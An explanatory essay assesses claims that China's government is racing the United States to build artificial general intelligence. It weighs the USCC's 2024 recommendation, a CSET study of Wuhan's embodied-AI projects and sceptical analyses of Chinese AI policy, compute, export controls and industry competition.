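# The US-China race to build artificial general intelligence: claims about state supercomputing programmes and how to assess them

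## What a claim about an AGI race asserts

The United States and China both spend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2017 American officials, congressional advisers and company executives have increasingly said the two countries are in a race. The strongest version of the claim is that China's government is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, before the United States does. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects security, took this claim seriously enough to call in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as MeriTalk reported. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, disagrees, and told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of China's policymakers.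 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies spread the story partly because it served their interests.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from loosely defined terms and from treating several separate claims as one.

### The technical terms

Who counts as pursuing AGI depends on how it is defined. The USCC's 2024 definition, restated in Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), requires systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to what most writers call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Chinese documents use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*,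 translated as either "general AI" or "AGI". Luong, a USCC analyst, notes that in these documents the term refers to broadly capable AI, without equating such AI with human intelligence. A Chinese plan to develop such AI might therefore meet the CNAS definition but fall well short of the USCC's.

President Trump dislikes the word "AI", and his administration now often writes "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with Beijing, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean ordinary AI chips. Neither usage is evidence that anyone is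 pursuing superintelligence in the older sense.

Compute is the computing power available to train or run AI systems. In training, a model learns patterns from large datasets. In inference, the trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. Both run mainly on accelerators, specialised chips for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend line. Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Luong estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at its rated peak for AI work. At 40 per cent of that peak, 100,000 H100s would take nearly five months to complete a run of Grok 4's size.

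Those chips would also have to form a cluster, a group of accelerators with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Chips in scattered data centres can serve customers but cannot easily train a single model together, so a country's total stock overstates the largest run it could attempt. Luong writes that hardware failures are inevitable when thousands of GPUs run in parallel for long periods, and engineers have to build in enough redundancy that a local fault does not ruin the whole run.

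Governments often describe supercomputers in exaflops, or billions of billions of FLOP a second. The figure means little without the precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Scientific simulation usually needs 64 bits, while AI training can work with 16 or 8. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion FLOP a second at 64 bits, 990 trillion at 16 and 1,980 trillion at 8. A "one-exaflop" machine could therefore contain about 15,000 H100s if rated at 64 bits, 1,000 at 16 or 500 at 8. American regulators avoid this problem with a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the data it handles, which the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) lists as total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying speed in trillions of operations a second by bits gives the H100 a score of about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits.

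An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Most Chinese labs release their models this way. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to the USCC glossary, it saves compute, but the "student" model usually remains weaker than its "teacher".

Finally, export controls are the US rules that have limited China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022. For four years, the rules left the status of "remote access" unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses this term for a Chinese company renting time on restricted chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, without importing them. A November 2026 rule now requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide such companies with more than a set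 amount of compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

### Four claims in one

Someone who says that China is racing the United States to AGI is asserting four things:

- Beijing aims at AGI. The people who set national policy have chosen it as a goal.
- Beijing has organised a programme to reach it.
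- The programme has the means: enough chips, electricity, money and skilled people.
- China is close enough to the American frontier for its progress to matter to the outcome.

A programme to build AGI implies an aim to build it, but otherwise one of the four claims can easily be true while another is false. A government can want AGI and do nothing about it, or organise a serious effort and lack the chips. A country can also have an AI industry just behind the frontier while its government does not care about AGI. The full race claim requires all four, so a person who is 70 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 24 per cent sure of the whole.

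Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Chan's testimony concerns the aim. In the same passage he describes a "full-stack" Chinese effort running from chips to applications, so he is not denying that China is trying hard at AI. Transformer's report that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute bears on whether a programme exists. On means, UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) relays the USCC's finding, in its 2026 annual report, that a significant gap in computing power remains. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones concern closeness, and in late 2026 these range from three to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. They compare models from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so they measure the industry's position and don't show whether a state project is behind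 it.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another, especially when the evidence is a large computer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that China recently took the lead in conventional supercomputing with the most powerful "microprocessor-driven" computer. It distinguishes conventional supercomputing, which serves scientific modelling and simulation, from the GPU-based computing that trains and runs AI. The machine therefore shows that China can build large computers, but it is only weak evidence that China can train large models, and very little evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

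Even a true AI supercomputer is weak evidence that a government is pursuing AGI. A government that wanted AGI would probably build one, but so would a government that wanted better weather forecasts, new materials and more productive factories. The US Department of Energy, for example, wants new AI supercomputers to support its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to 26 energy and science challenges. A Chinese analyst who took those machines as proof of an American state AGI project would be wrong about the programme's stated goals. To infer a government's aim from a machine, one needs to know what it runs, who allocates time on it and what its operators have orders to produce.

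The word "race" can also shift in meaning. Lin (2026) observes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that practically every congressional briefing on the subject mentions China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Leading in AI could mean having the best models, the most users or the most automated factories. Even the USCC, the commission that called for a race to AGI in 2024, says in *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026) that the two countries hold "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". Two governments can therefore compete fiercely over AI without both having AGI as their goal.

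### What makes a project a state programme

The claim about a programme depends on what a government does. A government directs a project when it sets the goal, chooses who runs the work and can redirect or stop it. The term "state programme" is most useful when it refers to a project the government directs, because direction is the only relationship that lets an outsider infer the state's purpose from the project's.

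Funding is a weaker form of state involvement than direct control. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. This lowers the cost of training a model but doesn't determine which model gets trained. Encouragement is weaker still. The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 sets targets for the adoption of AI across the economy, and companies decide how to profit from them. Neither policy puts an official in charge of a training run, though Beijing is certainly steering the industry in a broad sense, and Luong puts both policies under the heading "State-Directed Open AI".

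Hosting is the easiest relationship to misread, because maps and national totals make it look like ownership. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) tracked where firms in the AI supply chain have their headquarters and where they operate. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in that chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while operations there account for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control. Likewise, the location of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia or Texas does not establish that the Chinese or US government controls it.

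American officials tend to blur these lines when writing about China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November, called the release of open-weight models "a deliberate PRC strategy" with the backing of "state policy and capital". If that is right, the state encourages and funds these releases for a purpose, which the committee identifies as global dependence on Chinese models, but this does not establish that the state is directing a project to build AGI. It is also hard to tell support from direction in China from outside, because the Communist Party can press private companies without leaving a contract or budget line. That is a reason to look for signs of direction, such as compulsory pooling of chips or the assignment of staff, rather than presume it.

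### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

People on both sides of the argument compare state AI programmes to the Manhattan Project. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The executive order behind the Genesis Mission likens that programme to the Manhattan Project, but the Institute for Progress objects that the original "had one goal, not 26".

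The original Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which began out of fear that Germany would build one first. The Washington Times (2024) describes it as a secret "crash project". Its goal was a single weapon, and a test could show whether it had succeeded. It had a central command under General Leslie Groves of the US Army, who from September 1942 controlled its sites, contractors and claims on scarce materials. It was so secret that most of its workers did not know what they were making. It also took a large share of the nation's resources. It had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, employed some 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and absorbed around 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

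The same share today would be about $120 billion a year for the United States and $80 billion for China. American companies have passed the US figure without a state programme. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025. The equivalent figure for China's major cloud providers is under $40 billion, though another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. The Department of Energy, by contrast, has awarded $320 million for the Genesis Mission's technology platform. Companies can spend as much as a Manhattan Project would require without the state directing them, so a large spending total is not by itself evidence of a state programme.

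These features need not all appear together. The Apollo programme had a single goal, central command and enormous resources, but it happened largely in public. The involvement of private companies doesn't rule out a state project either, since DuPont and Union Carbide ran much of the Manhattan Project's industrial plant under contract. A single goal and central command matter most, because they make a project the state's own. AGI is an awkward fit on both counts. There is no agreed test for whether it has been achieved, and even the USCC's 2024 proposal stressed public-private partnerships and offered no specific investment strategy, according to Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

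### A short chronology

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the 2030 goal and alarmed Washington. The Biden administration imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 19 November 2024 the USCC called for an American AGI project. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems despite the chip controls. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold their AI dialogue and to meet again by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said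 before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, and Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported that Tencent's president expected it to slow the training of the company's models.

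## The case that China's government is racing to build AGI

The best-known official statement of the race claim is still the USCC's November 2024 recommendation that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the technology chapter of the USCC's 2024 report.

The commission wanted Congress to grant multiyear contracting authority. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so an agency can't easily promise a company that it will still be buying when a new data centre opens three years later. The commission also wanted a "DX rating", the Pentagon's top priority grade, for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase broad enough to cover chips and perhaps the electrical equipment that data centres need. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any with a lower rating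 or none.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would contract AI companies to do the work, as it had contracted industry for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The commission left the details to the executive branch.

### The evidence in the 2024 report

The chapter's evidence is mostly China's record of mobilising the state to get technologies it considered strategic. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 after a national effort called Project 596. Two state research programmes, begun in 1986 and 1997, funded work that included Tianhe-1A, once the world's fastest supercomputer. Under Xi Jinping the Communist Party has tightened its control of research, and in 2023 it announced a central commission to make decisions on science and technology.

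The USCC then places AI in this pattern. Google's AlphaGo beat China's top Go player in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council issued its AI plan two months later. The chapter cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, before a further fund raised $47.5 billion. It also mentions "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. The argument is that a government with this record is unlikely to leave the century's most important technology to others.

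That is a reasonable argument about what Beijing could do and how it might behave once it had decided that AGI mattered, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing has made that decision. The chapter describes China as pursuing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making, all of which a government could pursue without an interest in AGI. The commission also reports that the United States leads in most of the building blocks and that China is having "mixed success". It quotes researchers who found that most of the state's investment funds for strategic industries fall short of their ambitions.

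Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made this criticism on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for support and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He argued that a commission proposing a wartime-style effort should have shown its evidence if it had any, though he did not claim that China was definitely not racing.

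Lovely also found technical errors. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5. He noted that the report elsewhere describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". He also objected to the definition of AGI, because matching people and surpassing the sharpest minds are different thresholds and the commission did not specify which would complete the project. The copy of the recommendation in USCC's online list, *Recommendations*, also mistakenly says "usurp" instead of "surpass".

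The errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they have little bearing on what Beijing wants. The lack of evidence matters more. Lovely later argued that the commission's failure to find any was fairly convincing evidence against the claim. That depends on how hard the commission looked, and the chapter covered three technologies besides AI and never set out to establish whether Beijing was pursuing AGI. Beijing might also have decided to race recently and in secret, in which case public plans from 2017 would not reveal it.

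Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Kuiken came closest to answering in the Axios interview three months later. He said he had told his fellow commissioners that "we should assume" China could surprise the United States at any time with how advanced it was, and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said complacency worried him more than a lack of regulation. Kuiken was defending a planning assumption, not a finding. His remark about the intelligence agencies suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the commission was not relying on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

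### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme. Its closest step was the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including AGI. The committee studies the subject and has no mandate to build anything. The president launched the Genesis Mission, which was also compared to the Manhattan Project but has different goals.

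The commission's priorities changed within a year. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. None of the nine that are public mentions AGI. The tenth, on "advanced technology competition", appears only in a classified annex, so it may or may not concern AGI. The large technology initiative that year was "Quantum First", a national goal for quantum computing by 2030, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with it. AI came up mainly in relation to chips. The commission wanted Chinese customers to have access to the most advanced chips they may lawfully use only by renting time on them in the cloud, under licence and with checks on who was renting.

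By 2026 the commission's public emphasis had shifted to data and to control of the whole AI industry. In August, Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report. The AI chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), "Silicon to Sovereignty", is about China's attempt to control every layer of the industry, from chips to models. A country could attempt that for self-sufficiency or exports, whether or not it was also pursuing AGI.

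The commission's report makes 30 recommendations. The AI recommendations described in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news summary, deal with practical risks. The commission wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary does not mention an AGI programme, but it covers only some of the recommendations.

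The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, published two days later, has a similar emphasis. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and its findings concern the lack of an American open-weight model that can match Chinese ones on price and performance. Annexes cover state support for Chinese developers and one developer, Zhipu's, links to the Chinese military's cyberspace force. Such links would show that the state has uses for the industry's models, but it might well have those uses without seeking AGI.

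None of this amounts to a retraction. The AGI recommendation was still on the commission's website in February 2026, and Luong's staff paper repeated its definition of AGI the following month. Schriver and Kuiken, who defended the idea in 2025, now chair and vice-chair the commission. The commission also picks new subjects each year, so its silence about an old proposal is weak evidence that the commissioners have changed their minds. But anyone who cites the USCC today for the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI is mostly citing a 2024 document that did not argue for it.

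### The Wuhan study and the other route to AGI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a more substantial factual case. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) says that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and that DeepSeek, other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government share that goal. William Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources. The paper defines AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive operations, a lower bar than the commission's.

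They also argue that Americans are judging the race by the wrong measures. Most comparisons of the two countries count chips and rank large language models. If a different method can produce AGI, China could be behind on both and still build it first.

A large language model learns from a fixed store of text by predicting what comes next. Hannas and colleagues describe an alternative, "embodiment", in which a system acts in an environment, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour. The environment can be physical, such as a factory, or a detailed simulation. Developers build in "values" from the start, partly to motivate the system to explore and partly to keep what it learns in line with the Communist Party's priorities. Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the best-known advocate of this approach in China. His slogan is "small data, big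 tasks". If he is right, the shortage of advanced chips would matter less, because the system would need far less training data.

Wuhan, a large city in central China, is the test site. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry and science. Under the plan, companies and public services use the AI, their activity generates data about real conditions, and developers use that data to improve the system before redeploying it. The developers hope that enough contact with real work will eventually turn a collection of useful tools into general intelligence. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies.

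The second part of the project is a "large-scale social simulator", built by an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. It simulates a society using data on individuals, groups and public services. A researcher at Zhu's Beijing institute said in 2025 that it contained millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test how this population responds to a policy, and the AI would learn about human behaviour from the same tests. Zhu has said it could help manage very large cities, including by monitoring the movement of people.

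Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project to the rest of the country if it succeeds or shows promise. They point out that Chinese governments often try a technology in one city first. They say brain-inspired research in the same development zone offers another path to AGI, and they cite a vice-minister of science who in 2024 called for exploring several paths.

This is much better evidence of interest in AGI than the commission offered. State institutes have named AGI as their purpose, a senior official has discussed how to reach it, and a 2025 guide for AGI research from the National Natural Science Foundation, a government funding body, covers simulations of this kind. The Wuhan work goes beyond state encouragement, because a state academy and a state university run much of it.

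It is less certain that this amounts to a national race. The study says that companies, institutes and the national government share the goal, and its endnote for that sentence cites DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET paper on Chinese institutions doing AGI research. These sources support the claim about companies and institutes better than the claim about the government. The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is also ambiguous. The study translates it as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of the Wuhan platform and as "AGI" in the description of the platform's purpose, though the planners may have meant only an AI service with many uses.

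The project is also small compared with frontier AI projects. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. The study does not give the precision, but at 16 bits this would equal about 400 H100s. That might be enough to make progress if embodiment needs far less compute, but the study does not show that it does. Accounts of what the simulator can do come largely from the people building it, and the study reports no tests comparing its abilities with those of other systems.

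A government racing to build AGI might still spread its money over language models, robots, simulators and brain science. The Manhattan Project developed several methods of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. But General Groves could shift resources between them. The Wuhan study describes two large research blocs with overlapping aims, and it does not identify anyone with comparable authority over both.

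### The argument from stakes

Some people who want the United States to race argue that the first country to automate AI research would gain so large an advantage that even a modest chance of China getting there first justifies acting. They therefore do not think they need to show that Beijing is racing now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He argued that AI systems would soon be able to do the work of AI researchers. Hundreds of millions of copies, working day and night, might then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI until people are no longer needed. A country that was a year ahead when this began could finish with an enormous military lead, like the one the American-led coalition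 had over Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner predicted that China's leaders would make extraordinary efforts to build AGI once they understood what it meant, but his argument did not depend on their having already organised themselves to do so.

Company leaders have made the same argument. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended export controls partly because he expected AI to help build better AI, so that a temporary lead could become a durable one. He and his competitors stand to gain from policies that favour American AI companies, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as central to the American debate over technology controls on China.

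The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also describes a race, but argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. That could be true even if nobody ever built AGI, so the plan isn't evidence that China's government is racing to build it.

The argument from stakes depends on AI being able to take over AI research fairly soon, on this speeding up progress a great deal, and on the resulting lead lasting. The United States was alone in having nuclear weapons for only four years, and Soviet spies helped to end its monopoly. AI may be easier to copy than a bomb. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American lead might be hard to keep. The argument also depends on it mattering a great deal which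 country is ahead. Kuiken told Axios that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", and most supporters of the argument would agree.

If all of that is right, the argument can go a long way without good evidence about China. If *p* is the probability that China is racing, and *q* is the amount by which an American programme would reduce China's chance of winning such a race, the programme lowers the overall chance of a Chinese victory by *p* × *q*. If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 5 percentage points, the reduction is half a percentage point. Someone who valued the loss from a Chinese victory at $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, should be willing to pay $500 billion for that reduction. This would fund an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, relative to GDP, for about four years. If the programme's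 only drawback were its price, a 10 per cent chance that China was racing would be enough to justify it.

An American programme might also provoke a race that would not otherwise have happened. Let *h* be the amount by which it would raise the chance of a Chinese victory if China were not already racing. The net reduction in risk is then *p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *h*. With *p* at 10 per cent, the benefit disappears once *h* reaches about 0.6 percentage points. With *p* at 70 per cent, *h* would have to reach about 12 points. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters whether China is already racing. Someone who thinks it probably isn't would have to be almost certain that an American programme would not lead Beijing to start, in order to favour the programme.

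The same uncertainty matters less for some other policies. Better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be useful whether China's government is racing now, might start later or only wants to help its companies. It is also unlikely to provoke a crash programme in Beijing. A publicly announced American project to reach AGI first is much more likely to provoke one, so it needs better evidence that China's government is racing.

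The commission has at least been open about making this kind of assumption about quantum computing. In its 2025 recommendation on the subject, the USCC "presumes" that China is racing to build a machine able to break current encryption and is probably hiding its most advanced work. It justifies this by arguing that coming second could have irreversible consequences. That may be a sensible way to plan for a danger, but the presumption isn't evidence that the danger exists.

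## The case that China's government is pursuing something else

People who doubt the race claim mostly accept that China's government treats AI as a priority, but they dispute what Americans infer from that. Some argue that Beijing wants AI for its factories and hospitals, others that the companies racing to build AGI are American, and others that Beijing doesn't control enough of China's AI industry to run a race. Because the full race claim has four parts, it can be false even if only some of these objections are right.

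### Adoption instead of AGI

Chan, a Brookings fellow, told Congress in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of China's policymakers. He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will raise output across the economy. He says China is running "several different AI races". One is for efficiency, in which developers try to get more out of scarce chips, for example by designing models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Another is for adoption, in which they give models away so that programmers around the world build on them. A third is to put AI into physical products. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

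Chan gives two reasons for this approach in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Export controls and a shortage of capital make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones on compute, so they compete in other ways. Beijing also steers them towards adoption through policies such as AI+. Chan adds that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government in a hurry to train the largest possible models would probably have let its companies buy the chips. But Beijing might still want AGI eventually and have judged that depending on an American supplier was more dangerous than having fewer chips.

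RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by Chan and four colleagues, gives Beijing's targets for 2030: an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Beijing therefore expects the use of AI to be worth about ten times as much as the industry that makes it. Its tools include an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, vouchers for subsidised compute and state-backed laboratories. It is also building a national network to pool computing power across public and private data centres. This allows many users to share scattered data centres, but does not turn them into a single cluster for one enormous training run.

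This evidence consists of published plans, targets and budgets. It deserves some weight because Chinese officials learn from such plans what their superiors want, so the plans are instructions as well as publicity. But a secret goal would not appear in them. The testimony, the essay and the RAND study also share an author, so they count as one well-informed reading of Chinese policy rather than three independent ones.

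Both sides cite China's work on robots as evidence. Chan treats AI in factories as an alternative to pursuing AGI, while Hannas and colleagues, in their study of Wuhan, treat it as a route to AGI. According to Transformer, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, shares Zhu Songchun's view that true AGI must be embodied. Spending on robots therefore doesn't show what Beijing wants unless officials also explain what the spending is for.

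Beijing may have prioritised AI adoption by choice or because it lacked chips. An essay in American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state may sincerely have judged that most of AI's benefits will come from its use, in which case a larger supply of chips would not change the policy much. If scarcity explains the policy, more chips could remove the main reason for restraint. Chan includes both explanations but does not say how much each contributes.

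### A race among American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is between American companies. They wrote that these companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify their requests for new power plants, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and China's leaders have not made it a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-style project. They took a Chinese law of April 2025, which promises private businesses stronger protection, as a sign that the state was relaxing its control.

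In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will eventually let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). However, he disputes the premise that China has entered the race.

His claim that the story is largely a Western one rests on American hearings, advertisements and lobbying documents. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to protecting American values, and that several senators then made the same link. According to a Transformer article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal. The AI Now Institute, a research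 group critical of the technology industry, also found that many of the story's loudest proponents were in the American defence establishment.

This is good evidence of how the story spread in Washington, but it doesn't show that the story is false, because people can spread a true story for selfish reasons. China's 2017 plan had already alarmed Washington, so the companies did not invent the rivalry from nothing. The case against the race claim rests instead on Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's reading of Chinese policy, which relies partly on AI+, as Chan's does.

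### Firms and provinces against one another

In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin argues that Washington has mistaken a chaotic market for a plan. He thinks market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. Chinese commentators call the resulting competition *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning that it is so intense that the rivals wear themselves out.

In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. In 2026 DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 per cent cut to the price of its V4-Pro model. Companies also poach one another's researchers rather than training new ones. More than thirty provincial governments are backing rival companies, sometimes in another province. The government of Anhui, an eastern province, gave regional competition as the reason for its AI investments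 and did not cite national security or Beijing's directives.

Beijing seems unhappy that provinces are duplicating each other's AI projects. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Xi Jinping has questioned whether every province needs to develop "the same few things", including AI and computing power, and that the national planning agency has promised to prevent "disorderly competition". Beijing would have less need to complain about duplication if it firmly controlled a national programme.

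RAND documents plenty of government help for Chinese AI developers, but it seems less likely that these companies are destroying one another's profits on government orders. A government directing them would presumably want them to earn money for chips. Many people in Washington see the industry very differently. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) describes Chinese developers as closing the gap with American ones "at the behest of" the Communist Party and with its substantial help.

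Lin's evidence describes what companies and provinces do, so it does not depend on anyone's stated intentions. It is evidence against an organised programme, but Beijing could want AGI and have failed to organise the industry around it. Lin also accepts that Beijing has the legal power to compel its companies. Wasteful competition can still produce a strong industry. Ming Liao, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told INSEAD Knowledge that China probably does not need so many large language models, but that the companies that survive could be very strong global competitors. Chinese companies could therefore reach the frontier without Beijing having planned it.

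### The believer and the sceptic

*An anon asks the question*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, presents the disagreement as a debate between two invented characters in early 2025. The Believer first cites the Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, which called in spring 2023 for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Skeptic replies that the industry ministry took up the phrase as a focus of a funding round, alongside the Metaverse, for projects that aimed at data centres with just 1,024 GPUs.

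The Believer then cites the Bank of China's January 2025 promise of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to AI companies over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is $28 billion a year, that it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks dislike risky bets.

The Skeptic and the Believer also disagree about regulation. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public. The Skeptic takes this as proof that Beijing will slow AI down for the sake of control. The Believer answers that caution can come from taking AGI seriously, since Chinese thinkers have warned that AGI might threaten human survival and would not worry about that if they thought AGI was impossible.

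The Believer's best argument about the present is that nobody in China has built a cluster of 100,000 chips because export controls keep Chinese companies from getting enough of them. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough in theory for several such clusters, but that they are spread across small, often underused data centres. The Skeptic argues that if investors or officials believed AGI was close, someone would have gathered the chips together.

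This is the Skeptic's best point, although the Skeptic exaggerates what the chips could do. Many of the AI chips sold in China that year were Nvidia H20s, which run at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed for 16-bit calculations. A million H20s would therefore equal roughly 150,000 H100s, enough for one very large cluster by the standards of the time. Building that cluster would still have been a clear sign of intent, and ChinaTalk knew of nobody doing so.

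ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. It credits the Believer with showing that DeepSeek's success had changed the conversation, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both the premier and Xi within weeks. It also objects to treating China as a single actor, because some founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results. Qian, in *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, illustrates the problem with a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". She advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first define "AGI" and specify whom they mean by "China".

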